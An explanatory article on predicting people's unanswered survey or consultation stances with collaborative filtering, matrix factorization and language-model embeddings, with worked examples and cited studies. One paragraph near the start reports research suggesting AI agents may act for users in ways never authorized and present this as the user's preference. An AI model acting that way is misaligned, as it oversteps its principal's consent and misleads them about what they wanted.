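# Predicting people's unstated preferences from their stated ones, with collaborative filtering and language models

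## What does it mean to predict a view someone never gave?

Preference inference uses a person's answers to some questions to predict their stance on a question they have not answered. Survey researchers use it to fill in missing data. Some online platforms use it to estimate how participants would have voted on proposals they never saw, and researchers also want it for AI systems that must act for many people at once. The two main methods are collaborative filtering and language models. Collaborative filtering, which is also used to recommend films and products, fills in a person's missing answers from the answers of people who responded similarly to other questions. Language models, which learn from very large amounts of text to predict which words come next, can also use the meaning of a question.

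Prediction starts from a vote matrix, a table with one row per person and one column per value item. A value item is any statement or question on which a person can take a stance. In the invented example below, six people each answered a short survey in one of two years. A question mark marks an unrecorded answer.

| Person | Year | The state should reduce income differences | Taxes on high incomes should rise | Cannabis should be legal | Cities should ban cars from their centers |
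|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2024 | Agree | Agree | ? | ? |
| Ben | 2024 | Disagree | ? | ? | ? |
| Chloe | 2024 | Disagree | Disagree | ? | ? |
| Dev | 2026 | Agree | Agree | Agree | ? |
| Elif | 2026 | Disagree | Disagree | Disagree | ? |
| Femi | 2026 | Agree | Disagree | Agree | ? |

Ben opposes state action on income differences, and he skipped the question about taxes. Chloe and Elif share his view of income differences and both oppose the tax, so the obvious guess is that Ben would oppose it too. This means that he would have said "disagree" if he had answered this question, in this wording, in 2024. The guess should come with a probability, because the pattern has exceptions (Femi wants smaller income differences and still opposes the tax). It does not imply that Ben has ever thought about the tax. He may hold a settled view, make one up when someone asks, or have none.

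A person may have no view to predict, which becomes a serious problem when software acts on the guess. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that current frontier models systematically fail to distinguish questions that stated preferences settle from questions they leave open. An AI agent that shops or makes appointments for someone could therefore do things its user never authorized and present them as what the user prefers.

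Nobody can check the guess about Ben without asking him, so researchers test their methods on answers they already have. They hide some of these, called held-out answers, and have the model predict them from the rest. Then they compare the predictions with the held-out answers. Nearly every accuracy figure in this field comes from this kind of comparison.

### Skipped answers, missing years and unasked questions

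The question marks in the table have three causes. Ben did not answer a question that other people answered in the same year. The 2024 survey did not include the cannabis question, so Ana, Ben and Chloe could not answer it. Neither year's survey included the question about cars. In *AI-Augmented Surveys*, Kim and Lee (2023) distinguish the same three situations in the General Social Survey, which has tracked Americans' opinions since 1972. They call them missing data imputation, retrodiction and unasked opinion prediction. Their data cover 68,846 people and 3,699 questions, each reduced to two possible answers, over 33 rounds of the survey up to 2021. Most of the survey's questions appeared in only one or two rounds, so gaps of the second and third kind are normal in such data.

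The tasks differ in what information is available. For a skipped answer, a model can use the person's other answers and similar people's answers to the same question at the same time. For a missing year, the only answers to the question come from other people in other years, so prediction requires assuming that the question's ties to other opinions either held steady or changed in a way the model can learn. Kim and Lee give the example of same-sex marriage, which their data cover only from 2008 on, though a historian would like to know when attitudes began to change. For a question nobody has answered, a method that learns only from patterns of agreement can use only the person's general tendencies.

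The wording of the question is still available, and a language model can turn it into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. A new question about banning cars will have an embedding close to those of older questions about traffic or air pollution, so the model can use a person's answers to those questions to predict their answer to the new one. People can have embeddings too. Kim and Lee gave each respondent a list of 50 random numbers, then adjusted the lists during training until they helped predict that respondent's known answers.

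Kim and Lee then hid a tenth of the data at a time in three ways: single answers, all the answers to a question in a given year, and whole questions. They scored the predictions by AUC, the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen "yes" answer above a randomly chosen "no" answer, where 0.5 is guessing. Their best model reached 0.868 on skipped answers, 0.862 on missing years and 0.701 on unasked questions, which had no recorded answers at all. A standard form of collaborative filtering that ignores the wording of questions dropped further between skipped answers and missing years, from 0.856 to 0.807. The best model may score below 0.701 on a truly new topic. Kim and Lee picked the hidden questions at random, and the General Social Survey groups its questions in thematic blocks, so questions closely related to a hidden one could remain in the training data.

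### Why one opinion helps to predict another

Part of this success has little to do with the individual. Nearly everyone agrees with some statements, and a model can do fairly well by learning which ones. When Kim and Lee shuffled the respondents' embeddings, so that the model predicted each person's answers from another respondent's profile, its AUC on missing years fell from 0.857 to 0.720, still well above chance. The remaining gain depends on the fact that a person's opinions on some questions help predict their opinions on others.

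The usual name for this regularity is "constraint", a term from the political scientist Philip Converse. *The nature of belief systems in mass publics* (Converse, 1964) defines a belief system as a set of ideas and attitudes held together by constraint. At a single moment, constraint means "the success we would have in predicting" a person's further attitudes once we know one of them. In Converse's example, someone who opposes expanding Social Security probably also opposes nationalizing industry and sharply progressive income taxes. Over time, constraint means something stronger, the likelihood that a change in one belief will force a change in others.

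Converse thought that logic does little to connect a person's opinions. Nobody can consistently want higher public spending, lower taxes and a better budget balance, yet he noted that American adults who favored more welfare services tended to insist more on tax cuts. Broad principles, such as the survival of the fittest, do more to connect opinions, by making a set of specific positions feel like one position. He thought most of the connection was social, because people in the same circumstances share interests and information, and they receive opinions in packages that others put together. These packages can be surprising. The Shakers, a celibate American sect that withdrew from the world much as the Amish do, prized labor-saving technology and built a forerunner of the washing machine. A model has to learn such combinations from data because it could not deduce them.

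His main finding was that constraint is weak in the general public. He compared candidates for the US Congress in 1958 with a cross-section of the electorate on the same issues, using a coefficient that is 0 when two opinions are unrelated. The coefficient averaged 0.53 among the candidates and 0.23 among the public for pairs of domestic issues, and 0.39 and 0.11 for issue positions paired with party preference. Sometimes the public's opinions did not even line up in the expected direction. Politicians who favored federal aid to education were likely to favor an active role abroad, but applying that rule to ordinary voters would have given worse predictions than assuming no connection. The warning plausibly extends to language models, which learn which opinions go together from text, much of it written by people who care about politics more than most.

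Scholars have since disputed how much of that weakness was real. The main methodological objection, which Hare reviews in *Constrained Citizens?* (2021), is that a single survey question measures an attitude with error, which makes opinions look less connected than they are. *The Strength of Issues* (Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder, 2008) responded by using multiple measures instead of single questions, and Hare notes that better measurement has tended to reveal more order in public opinion. The public has also changed. Hare analyzed American election surveys from 1980 to 2016, allowing the tie between each issue and the left–right divide to vary over time. Social and cultural questions joined economic ones on that divide among voters at every level of political sophistication.

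That does not make individuals easy to predict. Lauderdale, Hanretty and Vivyan (2018), in *Decomposing Public Opinion Variation into Ideology, Idiosyncrasy, and Instability*, used a survey that put 13 policy questions to 1,137 Americans in January 2014 and again to 513 of them in late February. They modeled the position behind person *i*'s answer to question *j* in round *t* as a sum:

$$y_{ijt} = \beta_j\theta_i + \nu_{ij} + \varepsilon_{ijt}$$

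Here θ is the person's place on a single left–right line, and β is how strongly the question is tied to that line. Their product is the part of the answer that can be predicted from the person's other answers. ν is a leaning on this one question that is stable from January to February but that the line does not explain, and ε is whatever changes between the rounds. On average, the line accounted for 14% of the total variation between people, the stable personal leanings for 42%, and the changes for 45% (the figures do not sum to 100 because of rounding).

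A very crude model could capture the 14%, and adding a second line raised it to 24%, so richer models can predict some of the leanings that looked purely personal. We can't tell from 13 questions how far that can go. Views on immigration and marijuana were fairly stable in this survey, yet almost impossible to predict from a person's place on the line. The 45% is a firmer limit, because if a person's answer shifts within two months, even a model that knows their lasting traits perfectly will sometimes be wrong. With only two rounds, Lauderdale and colleagues could not separate careless answering from real changes of mind. They expected still more instability on less prominent issues. Their data also showed Converse's contrast between politicians and the public. On the issues both groups answered, the single line accounted for 55% of the variation among state legislators and 15% among citizens.

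Coppock and Green (2022) found that even political elites, whose opinions predict one another well at any given moment, lacked constraint in Converse's stronger sense, in which changing one opinion changes related ones. Elites' opinions may predict one another because other people are more likely to reproach elites for inconsistent positions, an explanation the study explored in an experiment. So a model may correctly infer Ben's view of taxes from his view of income differences, but still predict poorly what he would think of taxes if someone changed his mind about income differences.

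### Why AI researchers want the gaps filled

Interest in preference inference has spread from survey research to AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems act in line with human intentions, preferences and norms. A common approach collects people's judgments of a model's outputs and trains a second model to predict such judgments. Halpern (2026) points out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that this second model must generalize to responses nobody judged, requests nobody tried and people nobody sampled. In the vote matrix, this means filling new columns and new rows as well as scattered cells.

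Konya, Qiu and colleagues (2022), in *Elicitation Inference Optimization for Multi-Principal-Agent Alignment*, consider an AI agent that acts for many people and argue that it is not feasible to ask each of them about everything relevant to the agent's decisions. With *N* people and *K* statements, there are *N* × *K* stances to know. If researchers collect only *n* answers and infer the other stances, the ratio *NK*/*n* is what Konya and colleagues call data efficiency. For example, if 10,000 people each respond to 20 of 1,000 statements, researchers have 200,000 answers for ten million stances, a data efficiency of 50. The ratio counts inferred stances whether or not they are correct, so it means little without a measure of accuracy.

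*Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (2023) treats people's attention as a limited resource and recommends the same kind of prediction, which it calls elicitation inference, as one way to get more out of it. Another motive is fairness. When some groups cast many more votes than others in an online consultation, the raw tallies are biased, and predicted votes might correct them.

### An answer, a choice and a considered view

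So far, "what Ben thinks about the tax" has meant how he would answer a survey question. Suppose he would answer "disagree". Next month he votes for a local levy on high earners because it would keep a hospital open. Later he spends a weekend going through the public accounts and concludes that the tax is fair. Ben's "preference" could mean his survey answer, his vote, or his conclusion after studying the accounts, and a prediction that is right about one can be wrong about the others.

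Kim and Lee's figures, like any test on held-out survey answers, measure how well a model predicts what people told an interviewer, not whether those people act accordingly. *Mind the Gap* (2026) describes the divergence between people's stated preferences and their actual behavior as well documented in psychology and behavioral economics, and studies the same discrepancy in language models. Even within a survey, people's opinions can conflict when a question becomes more concrete. Converse cites work showing that Americans who broadly supported principles of freedom and tolerance often withdrew that support in specific cases. He thought they held both opinions sincerely and had not noticed that one bore on the other.

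What someone would endorse after reflection is the hardest of the three to test, because there is usually no recorded answer to check a prediction against. Some writers on AI alignment consider it the proper goal. *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* (2024) describes significant risks in any simulation of votes, and suggests that they are greater when the simulation assumes people have knowledge they lack. Researchers could let people deliberate and then ask them again, but the result might depend on which facts and arguments they encountered.

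Reflection can also change people's answers with very little prompting. Converse describes an experiment in which the psychologist William McGuire scattered the parts of several logical arguments through a long questionnaire for students, without mentioning that they were connected. When the students answered it again a week later, their answers contradicted one another significantly less. A model that perfectly predicted their first answers would have reproduced contradictions that some of the students removed within a week.

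## How does collaborative filtering fill in a missing answer?

Collaborative filtering began as a way to cope with too much to read. *GroupLens* (Resnick, Iacovou and colleagues, 1994) described software for Usenet, a worldwide system of discussion boards that carried more than 100 megabytes of new messages a day. Readers rated articles from 1 to 5, and the software predicted their ratings for articles they had not opened. It did not use the text of the articles. It assumed that people who agreed in the past would probably agree again. Resnick and colleagues called this task "matrix filling". Filling the gaps in a vote matrix is the same task, with value items in place of articles.

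### Predicting from similar people

Researchers now call the GroupLens approach a neighbor method. To fill in a person's missing answer, the software averages other people's answers to the same item, giving more weight to people whose past answers resemble that person's. In the following example with four invented people, a plus sign means support and a minus sign means opposition.

| Person | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 |
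|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gita | + | + | − | ? |
| Hugo | + | + | − | + |
| Iris | + | − | + | − |
| Jan | + | + | + | − |

To measure how similar two people are, subtract their disagreements from their agreements and divide by the number of items both answered. Gita and Hugo agree on all three items, so their similarity is 1. Gita agrees with Iris once and disagrees twice, which gives −1/3. With Jan she agrees twice and disagrees once, which gives 1/3. Now count each vote on item 4 as 1 or −1, multiply it by the voter's similarity to Gita, add up the results, and divide by the total size of the similarities, ignoring their signs:

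$$\frac{(1)(1) + (-\tfrac{1}{3})(-1) + (\tfrac{1}{3})(-1)}{1 + \tfrac{1}{3} + \tfrac{1}{3}} = \frac{1}{5/3} = 0.6$$

On a scale from −1 to 1, a score of 0.6 is a fairly strong guess that Gita would support item 4, even though two of the three recorded votes oppose it. Iris usually disagrees with Gita, so her opposition counts slightly in favor and cancels out Jan's. The prediction therefore depends on Hugo's vote. The method doesn't guarantee that people with this score support an item any particular share of the time.

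Three shared items are also weak evidence. Someone who voted by tossing a coin would have a one in eight chance of matching Gita on all three, so about 125 out of a thousand such people would look like perfect neighbors. Longer records make these chance matches rarer. The four people who tried an early version of GroupLens reported that the predictions took a while to become useful.

GroupLens used correlation coefficients, which compare each rating with that person's average and so account for people using the scale differently. If one reader only gives scores from 3 to 5, another only gives scores from 1 to 3, and their tastes match perfectly, a 5 from the first reader becomes a predicted 3 for the second.

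The same calculation can compare items instead of people. Hugo, Iris and Jan each voted opposite ways on items 3 and 4, so Gita's opposition to item 3 suggests that she would support item 4. Weighting her three votes by how closely each item's votes match those on item 4 again gives 0.6, although the two approaches generally give different answers.

GroupLens kept a separate matrix for each discussion group because, as Resnick and colleagues pointed out, two people may agree about technical articles but laugh at different jokes. Similarly, people who agree about taxes may disagree about abortion. But splitting a survey's matrix by topic would prevent the model from using someone's views on taxes to predict their views on abortion.

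### Matrix factorization

A contest made a different method popular. In 2006 Netflix, then an online DVD rental company, released more than 100 million ratings that about 500,000 customers had given to more than 17,000 films, and offered $1 million to the first team to beat its own predictions by 10 percent. The ratings covered only about 1 percent of the possible pairs of customer and film, so two customers with similar tastes might have rated few of the same films.

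Koren, Bell and Volinsky (2009), in *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems*, reported that matrix factorization predicted these ratings more accurately than classic neighbor methods. Their team was leading the contest at the time, and a merged team that included all three won it later that year. The improvement was modest in absolute terms, from a typical error (the root mean square) of 0.95 stars for Netflix's own system to the 0.86 required to win.

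Matrix factorization gives each person and each item a short list of numbers, called latent factors. A person's factors describe their leanings, and an item's factors describe which leanings go with supporting it. To predict an answer, the model multiplies each of the person's factors by the matching item factor and adds up the products. Koren and colleagues used such a sum to predict star ratings. For yes-or-no answers, Bergner, Halpin and Vie (2023), in *Multidimensional Item Response Theory in the Style of Collaborative Filtering*, convert it into a probability with the logistic function σ:

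$$P(\text{person } i \text{ agrees with item } j) = \sigma(b_j + u_{i1}v_{j1} + u_{i2}v_{j2} + \dots), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here *u* stands for the person's factors and *v* for the item's. The item offset *b* reflects how popular the item is with people who have no particular leaning. Suppose an item has an offset of 0.2 and factors (0.8, 0.4), and a person has factors (1.0, −0.5). The sum is

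$$0.2 + (1.0)(0.8) + (-0.5)(0.4) = 0.8$$

and σ(0.8) is about 0.69, so the model predicts a 69 percent chance that this person agrees. Someone whose factors are both zero would have a 55 percent chance, from the offset alone. For someone with exactly opposite leanings, (−1.0, 0.5), it would be 40 percent.

Much of a predicted rating often comes from offsets, the amounts by which a film's or person's ratings tend to differ from the average. In an example from Koren and colleagues, the average film gets 3.7 stars, *Titanic* gets 0.5 more than average, and a critical viewer named Joe gives 0.3 less than average. Combining these numbers predicts that Joe will give *Titanic* 3.9 stars, before any adjustment for his taste. Some models of yes-or-no answers also include an offset for each person, which in a survey can capture a tendency to agree with whatever the interviewer reads out.

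Nobody specifies in advance what the factors should mean. In *Active Matrix Factorization for Surveys*, Zhang, Taylor and colleagues (2019) factorized the answers of 64,600 Americans to 38 political questions from a 2016 election survey. The first factor mostly separated Democratic from Republican positions. The second seemed to separate policies with broad support in both parties, such as background checks for all gun purchases, from unpopular ones. Their basic formula had no item offset, so one of the factors probably had to represent each item's overall popularity. Such labels are always an interpretation. Reversing the sign of one factor for every person and every item would leave all the predictions unchanged.

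### Learning the numbers

As with Kim and Lee's embeddings, training typically starts from random numbers. It adjusts them to reduce a loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the recorded answers:

$$L = -\sum_{\text{recorded } (i,j)} \left[\,y_{ij}\ln p_{ij} + (1-y_{ij})\ln(1-p_{ij})\,\right] + \lambda\left(\sum_i \lVert u_i\rVert^2 + \sum_j \lVert v_j\rVert^2\right)$$

The answer *y* is 1 for agreement and 0 for disagreement, and *p* is the predicted probability of agreement. If the person in the example agrees, the prediction of 0.69 adds 0.37 to the loss. If they disagree, it adds 1.17. Confident mistakes add far more, such as 4.6 for a prediction of 0.99 when the person disagrees.

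A common training procedure goes through the recorded answers one at a time. Suppose the person in the example disagreed. The prediction was too high by 0.69, so the procedure multiplies this error by each of the item's factors and by a small step size, here 0.1, and subtracts the results from the person's factors. Leaving the penalty aside, this moves them from (1.0, −0.5) to about (0.94, −0.53), and the predicted chance of agreement falls from 69 to 68 percent. The procedure adjusts the item's factors in a similar way. Each step is tiny, but changing the person's factors also changes the predictions for every item they have not answered, so over many passes their answers to some questions influence the model's guesses about the others.

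The second part of the loss, the penalty, keeps the factors from growing too large. If a person has answered only one item and agreed with it, moving their factors further in the item's direction brings the prediction closer to certainty and lowers the first part of the loss. Without a penalty, the factors would keep growing. For example, suppose a model has one factor, every item has a factor of 1 and an offset of 0, and λ is 0.5. After one agreement, the person's factor settles at about 0.40, and the model gives them a 60 percent chance of agreeing with the next item. After ten agreements in a row, the factor reaches about 1.63 and the chance rises to 84 percent.

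Researchers choose the strength of the penalty and the number of factors by training the model with different settings and keeping those that best predict held-out answers. Bergner and colleagues tested this on simulated data, in which 1,000 artificial people answered 60 items according to three underlying factors. The AUC on hidden answers was 0.776 with one factor, 0.799 with two, 0.814 with three and 0.811 with nine, so using too few factors worsened predictions more than using too many.

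Zhang and colleagues found that four factors predicted answers to the 2016 survey better than two, but eight brought no further improvement. The Netflix models kept improving as Koren and colleagues added factors, even into the hundreds. Thousands of films probably differ in more ways than 38 survey questions, and the much larger Netflix dataset lets the models learn those differences.

Success with films is therefore weak evidence that the method will work on surveys. Golubovikj, Kavšek and Tkalčič's *Answers in the World Values Survey* compared collaborative filtering with standard ways of filling gaps in the survey, using 84,638 people's answers to 274 questions. The researchers hid between 10 and 50 percent of the answers and trained separate models for each country. Overall, collaborative filtering did about as well as the standard methods, but no better. On questions whose answers had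 no natural order, guessing the most common answer in the person's country was often right. The study tried only two fairly simple forms of collaborative filtering, so stronger versions might do better.

### The same formula in tests and parliaments

Researchers who design exams arrived at nearly the same formula decades before Netflix. In 1960 the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch proposed that the chance of a correct answer is σ(θ − *b*), where θ is the test-taker's ability and *b* is the question's difficulty. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50 percent. Later models in this tradition, known as item response theory, multiply ability by a "discrimination" weight that determines how sharply a question separates stronger from weaker test-takers. They can also include several abilities at once. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Item Response Theory*, give the version with several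 abilities as

$$\sigma(d + a_1\theta_1 + \dots + a_K\theta_K)$$

which is the matrix factorization formula in different letters. Political scientists use it too, to place legislators on a political spectrum according to their votes. These are called ideal-point models. Jackman (2001), in *Analysis of Roll Call Data via Bayesian Simulation*, describes votes with terms taken from testing, as the table shows.

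| | Matrix factorization | Item response model | Ideal-point model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What describes the person | Person factors | Abilities or traits | Ideal point |
| What multiplies it | Item factors | Discrimination | Discrimination |
| What the item adds | Item offset | Difficulty or intercept | Difficulty or intercept |
| Usual aim | Predict missing answers | Measure people | Locate legislators |

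Exam boards and recommender researchers make different choices because their aims differ. An exam board wants scores it can interpret, so it often decides in advance which questions measure which ability, and it usually requires that greater ability raise the chance of a correct answer. Opinion questions have no correct answer, so their weights can be positive or negative. Recommender researchers mostly keep whatever predicts best, even if nobody can interpret it.

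The fields also estimate the numbers differently. Psychologists usually treat test-takers as a random sample and average over the abilities each of them might have. Matrix factorization estimates every person's factors directly. Statisticians have long distrusted this approach because errors in the item estimates can persist however many people take the test. Bergner and colleagues defend it on the grounds that it is much faster on large datasets. Chen and colleagues note that the two approaches converge as the numbers of people and items both grow.

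Ideal-point models add a reason why the formula might be right. Clinton, Jackman and Rivers (2004), in *The Statistical Analysis of Roll Call Data*, developed a widely used method for estimating them. Suppose a legislator at position *x* is choosing between a "yes" outcome at position *y* and a "no" outcome at position *n*. If dissatisfaction grows with the square of the distance, the advantage of voting "yes" is

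$$(x-n)^2 - (x-y)^2 = (n^2 - y^2) + 2(y-n)x$$

This is an offset plus a weight multiplied by the legislator's position. If the bill would move policy from 0 to 1, the advantage is −1 + 2*x*, so legislators to the right of the midpoint, 0.5, lean towards "yes". Because random influences also affect the vote, the advantage determines only the probability of a "yes". Voteview's *Quadratic Utility Model* uses normally distributed noise, which produces a curve very similar to the logistic one.

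The reasoning works less well for survey statements, because a statement often gives one position without giving the alternative. People who want tax cuts may disagree with "taxes should rise slightly", and so may people who want a steep rise. With a single factor, the formula can only make agreement rise or fall steadily from one end of the spectrum to the other, so it can't represent a statement that appeals mainly to the middle.

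### New people and new questions

The model can't learn a new person's factors until they have answered some questions, which is called the cold start problem. Until then, the penalty leaves their factors at zero, so each prediction equals the item's offset, the same as for an average member of the population. Zhang and colleagues likewise started each new respondent at the average of the people in the training data and updated the estimate after every answer. They could speed this up by choosing informative questions first.

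Background information can help in the meantime. Koren and colleagues suggest learning a set of factors for each known attribute, such as gender, age group or income level, and adding these to the person's own. This seems harmless for films, but for political or moral views it means attributing opinions to someone because of the groups they belong to, until they have answered enough questions to correct the guess.

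Predictions are harder for new items than for new people. GroupLens made no prediction for an article that nobody had rated, because it had no ratings to average. Matrix factorization has no offset or factors for such an item, so it can't even fall back on the item's popularity. On platforms where participants write their own statements, every new statement has this problem. Early votes help, but they come from whoever happened to see the statement first.

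### When skipping depends on the answer

The methods described so far learn only from recorded answers, which are misleading if people with certain views are less likely to respond. Suppose 1,000 people see a proposal online, and half support it. If 80 percent of supporters vote but only 40 percent of opponents do, the matrix will contain 400 votes in favor and 200 against. A model with no other information will then predict 67 percent support among the 400 people who did not vote, when only 100 of them, or 25 percent, are supporters. The usual test would not reveal this error, because about 67 percent of the held-out votes would also be in favor.

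Statisticians call such answers "missing not at random" because whether an answer is missing depends on what it would have been. Gaps are less harmful when they depend only on recorded data. For example, if younger people vote less often, but people of the same age vote equally often whatever they think of the proposal, a model that accounts for age can still make unbiased predictions.

Marlin, Zemel and colleagues (2012), in *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption*, tested whether this problem occurs in practice. In 2006 they asked users of Yahoo's LaunchCast internet radio to rate ten songs drawn at random from a set of 1,000, then compared these ratings with those the same people had given during normal use. High ratings were far more common in normal use, partly because listeners could steer the service towards music they liked. Almost 65 percent also said their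 opinion of a song affected whether they rated it.

Marlin and colleagues estimated how likely a rating of each value was to appear in the normal data. From one star to five, the chances were 1.4, 1.1, 2.7, 6.3 and 22.5 percent. If 5,000 people had opinions about a song, with 1,000 at each star level, its true average would be 3.0 stars. At these rates, the service would record 340 ratings averaging about 4.4.

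A model that ignored the selection was off by 1.21 stars on average when predicting ratings for the randomly chosen songs, compared with 0.71 for a model that included the estimated chances. As the model that ignored selection became more complex, it fitted the normal ratings better, but its predictions for the randomly chosen songs got slightly worse.

The correction depended on having some randomly assigned ratings, in this case from 400 other users. When the model also had to learn the selection rates, the improvement was much smaller, even when it was given those estimates as a hint. It tended to treat almost all the missing ratings as two stars.

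People who choose what to rate don't always choose things they like. *Towards Reliable Recommender Systems for Rating Data* (2024) analyzed Yahoo ratings of songs that users had picked themselves and found that one star was the most common rating, followed by five. In a public consultation, this kind of selection would underrepresent people with mild opinions. Survey researchers can avoid much of the problem by assigning questions to people at random, though people may still refuse to answer sensitive ones. In 1994, Resnick and colleagues similarly planned to have participants in their next test rate every article in a training set.

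### People with unusual combinations of views

Even when answers are missing at random, the model will do worse for people whose combination of opinions is uncommon. In a country where people who want more redistribution usually also favor legal cannabis, a one-factor model can learn to predict one opinion from the other. It might then give someone who agreed with ten statements about redistribution an 84 percent chance of supporting legal cannabis, as in the earlier calculation. A religious socialist who gave the same ten answers but opposes legalization would get the same prediction.

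More answers from her might not help. Suppose she then disagrees with ten liberal statements about drugs and sexual morality. In a one-factor model where all the items have the same weight, her two sets of answers cancel out, her factor returns to zero, and the model gives her a 50 percent chance of agreeing with each statement. Although her views are entirely consistent, the model makes the same predictions for her as for someone who answered at random.

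A second factor could separate economic from moral views. But training will use one only if it improves predictions across the whole dataset by enough to outweigh the penalty, and a few unusual people contribute little to that improvement. Neighbor methods have a similar weakness. Until the socialist has answered questions about morality, most people whose answers match hers will be conventional left-wingers, and they will outvote the few who share her full combination of views.

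The pull towards common patterns is partly deliberate. An extreme estimate based on a few answers is often a fluke, so the penalty usually reduces the average error. In their simulation, Bergner and colleagues found that the penalty noticeably shrank the estimated traits. This shrinkage is reasonable for most people, but predictions for someone who really does hold unusual views may be repeatedly wrong even when the average accuracy is good.

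Some opinions are also too weakly related to the others for any number of factors to predict them well. Zhang and colleagues found that a few questions remained almost as hard to predict as a coin toss, even when the model had all of a respondent's other answers. They advise researchers who need to measure those opinions accurately to keep the questions in the survey.

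## How do language models predict answers to questions nobody has been asked?

Matrix factorization can't predict answers to a question that nobody has answered, such as the one about banning cars from city centers in the survey example at the start. But someone who read that question and knew what Dev thought of parking fees and bus lanes could make a reasonable guess at his answer. A language model can do something similar because it also works from the text.

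Researchers can use a language model to convert each question into an embedding, then learn how different people respond to different kinds of text. They can also put a person's earlier answers into a prompt and have the model predict the next one, or train the model itself on people's answers.

### From a sentence to item factors

STUMP, which Konya and colleagues introduced in 2022, combines a language model with latent factors. It describes each person with a list of learned numbers, as matrix factorization does, but it doesn't learn separate numbers for each item. Instead, it calculates an item's factors from the embedding of its text. Lequeu, Hafid and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Collective-Centric Evaluation of Preference Inference for Participatory Democracy*, give the formula as

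$$P(\text{person } i \text{ agrees with item } j) = \sigma(u_i \cdot W^{\top} e_j)$$

Here *u* is the person's factors and *e* is the embedding of the item's text. *W* is a projection, a table of weights that converts any embedding into item factors. The model learns *W* from the recorded votes and uses the same *W* for every item.

Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers, but suppose the embedding of "Cities should ban cars from their centers" is just (0.8, 0.6, 0.3). Suppose also that the projection calculates two factors from it:

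$$0.5(0.8) + 1.0(0.6) + 0(0.3) = 1.0$$
$$-1.0(0.8) + 0.5(0.6) + 0(0.3) = -0.5$$

If Dev's factors are (1.2, 0.4), the sum is (1.2)(1.0) + (0.4)(−0.5) = 1.0, and the model predicts a 73 percent chance that he supports the ban. The third number in the embedding has no effect. It might reflect how formal the sentence is, which wouldn't help predict votes.

Every recorded vote adjusts the projection a little, so votes on bus lanes and parking fees help determine the factors of a car ban that nobody has voted on. Using a projection also leaves far fewer numbers to learn in a large consultation. With 20 factors per statement, matrix factorization would have to learn 87,320 numbers for the 4,366 statements in the largest consultation that Lequeu and colleagues studied. A projection of embeddings with 768 numbers each, a common length, requires learning 15,360 numbers, however many statements there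 are.

The drawback of this saving is that the model can't adjust one item's factors without changing those of other items. The formula also has no item offset, so the model has to predict even a statement's general popularity from its text. If a proposal is unpopular because of a scandal last week, its wording may not reveal that, and a hundred votes against it will only partly correct the prediction.

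Remesh, a company that runs online consultations, uses this kind of model. Participants answer an open question in their own words and then vote on a few of the other responses. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023) describes the company's main model at the time as a language model combined with a latent factor model, which together estimate every participant's agreement with every response. Remesh's *The world's first collective dialogue system* explains that the "percent agree" figure its customers see is one of these estimates. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) describes a project in which Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders used predicted votes to help shortlist statements, but then all voted on the finished statements without any AI inference.

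### How many answers each person has to give

The boldest claim about STUMP, reported by Konya and colleagues, is that the number of answers needed from each person stayed constant as the numbers of people and statements grew. This would make STUMP more data-efficient at larger scales, because researchers could estimate more stances for each answer they collect. If every participant writes one statement and votes on five, a thousand participants cast 5,000 votes, from which the model estimates a million stances, or 200 per vote. With 10,000 participants, it estimates 100 million stances from 50,000 votes, or 2,000 per vote.

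A model could predict people's votes on new statements because each person's factors are a short list of numbers whose length doesn't depend on how many statements there are. Once the model has estimated these factors well, it can apply them to any number of new texts. But this assumes the new statements divide people in the same ways as the old ones. If a consultation about taxes moves on to assisted dying, five votes on taxes may be little help in predicting anyone's views on the new subject. Five yes-or-no votes also have only 32 possible combinations, so if everyone votes on the same five statements, the model can distinguish at most 32 kinds of people unless it has other information about them.

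The number of answers needed also depends on how researchers measure accuracy. According to Lequeu and colleagues, the original STUMP study found no improvement in accuracy beyond five answers per person. In their own tests on three consultations, they used 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or all of each participant's known votes. Balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on supporting and opposing votes, kept improving as they added votes.

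These results are compatible. If 80 percent of votes are in favor, a model that always predicts support is 80 percent accurate, but its balanced accuracy is 50 percent. Extra answers might help a model identify dissenters without changing its overall accuracy much. The two studies also used different data, so the choice of measure may not explain the whole difference.

Lequeu and colleagues also compared STUMP with other methods on 14 consultations, holding out a random 15 percent of the votes for the final test. They left out the part of the original model that adjusts for the context of each consultation, because most of their data did not include that information. A neural network that treats votes as links between people and statements had the highest average balanced accuracy, and STUMP scored slightly lower. Collaborative filtering based on similar people or similar statements also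 did well, without using the text.

The text may still be useful. The votes were held out at random, so most statements in the test still had other votes for the models to learn from. The largest consultation had about 200 votes per statement, enough for a model to learn a lot about each statement without its wording. Text matters most when a statement has few votes or none. But Kim and Lee's test with hidden questions showed how much weaker predictions become when there are no answers to learn from.

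Konya and colleagues also designed STUMP to transfer what it learns between languages. Some language models give a sentence and its translation similar embeddings, so votes on a French statement can inform predictions about a German one. Lequeu and colleagues found disparities in their results across the 22 languages of a consultation about the future of Europe.

### Similar sentences, opposite views

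All of these predictions depend on what an embedding captures about a text. Developers mostly build embedding models for tasks such as search, where texts about the same subject should have similar embeddings. "Raise the tax" and "do not raise the tax" share a subject and most of their words, so their embeddings will probably be similar, although hardly anyone agrees with both.

The problem is most obvious in a simple method that Lequeu and colleagues included in their comparison. It finds the statement with the most similar embedding among those the person has voted on, and predicts the same vote. If someone voted for "raise the tax", the method could predict that they would also vote for "do not raise the tax". Such mistakes may help explain the method's limited balanced accuracy. STUMP is less vulnerable because its projection can magnify small differences between embeddings when those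 differences help predict the recorded votes.

In *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics*, Blair, Procaccia and Tambe (2026) studied how often standard embeddings confuse closeness in meaning with closeness in preference. In one of their examples, a participant wrote that something should be legal and that religion has no place in politics. A second text used almost the same words to argue the opposite. A third agreed with the participant in different words, calling for laws free of religious influence. On a scale where 1 means two embeddings point in the same direction, a widely used model gave the opposing text a similarity of 0.87 to the original and the agreeing text 0.82.

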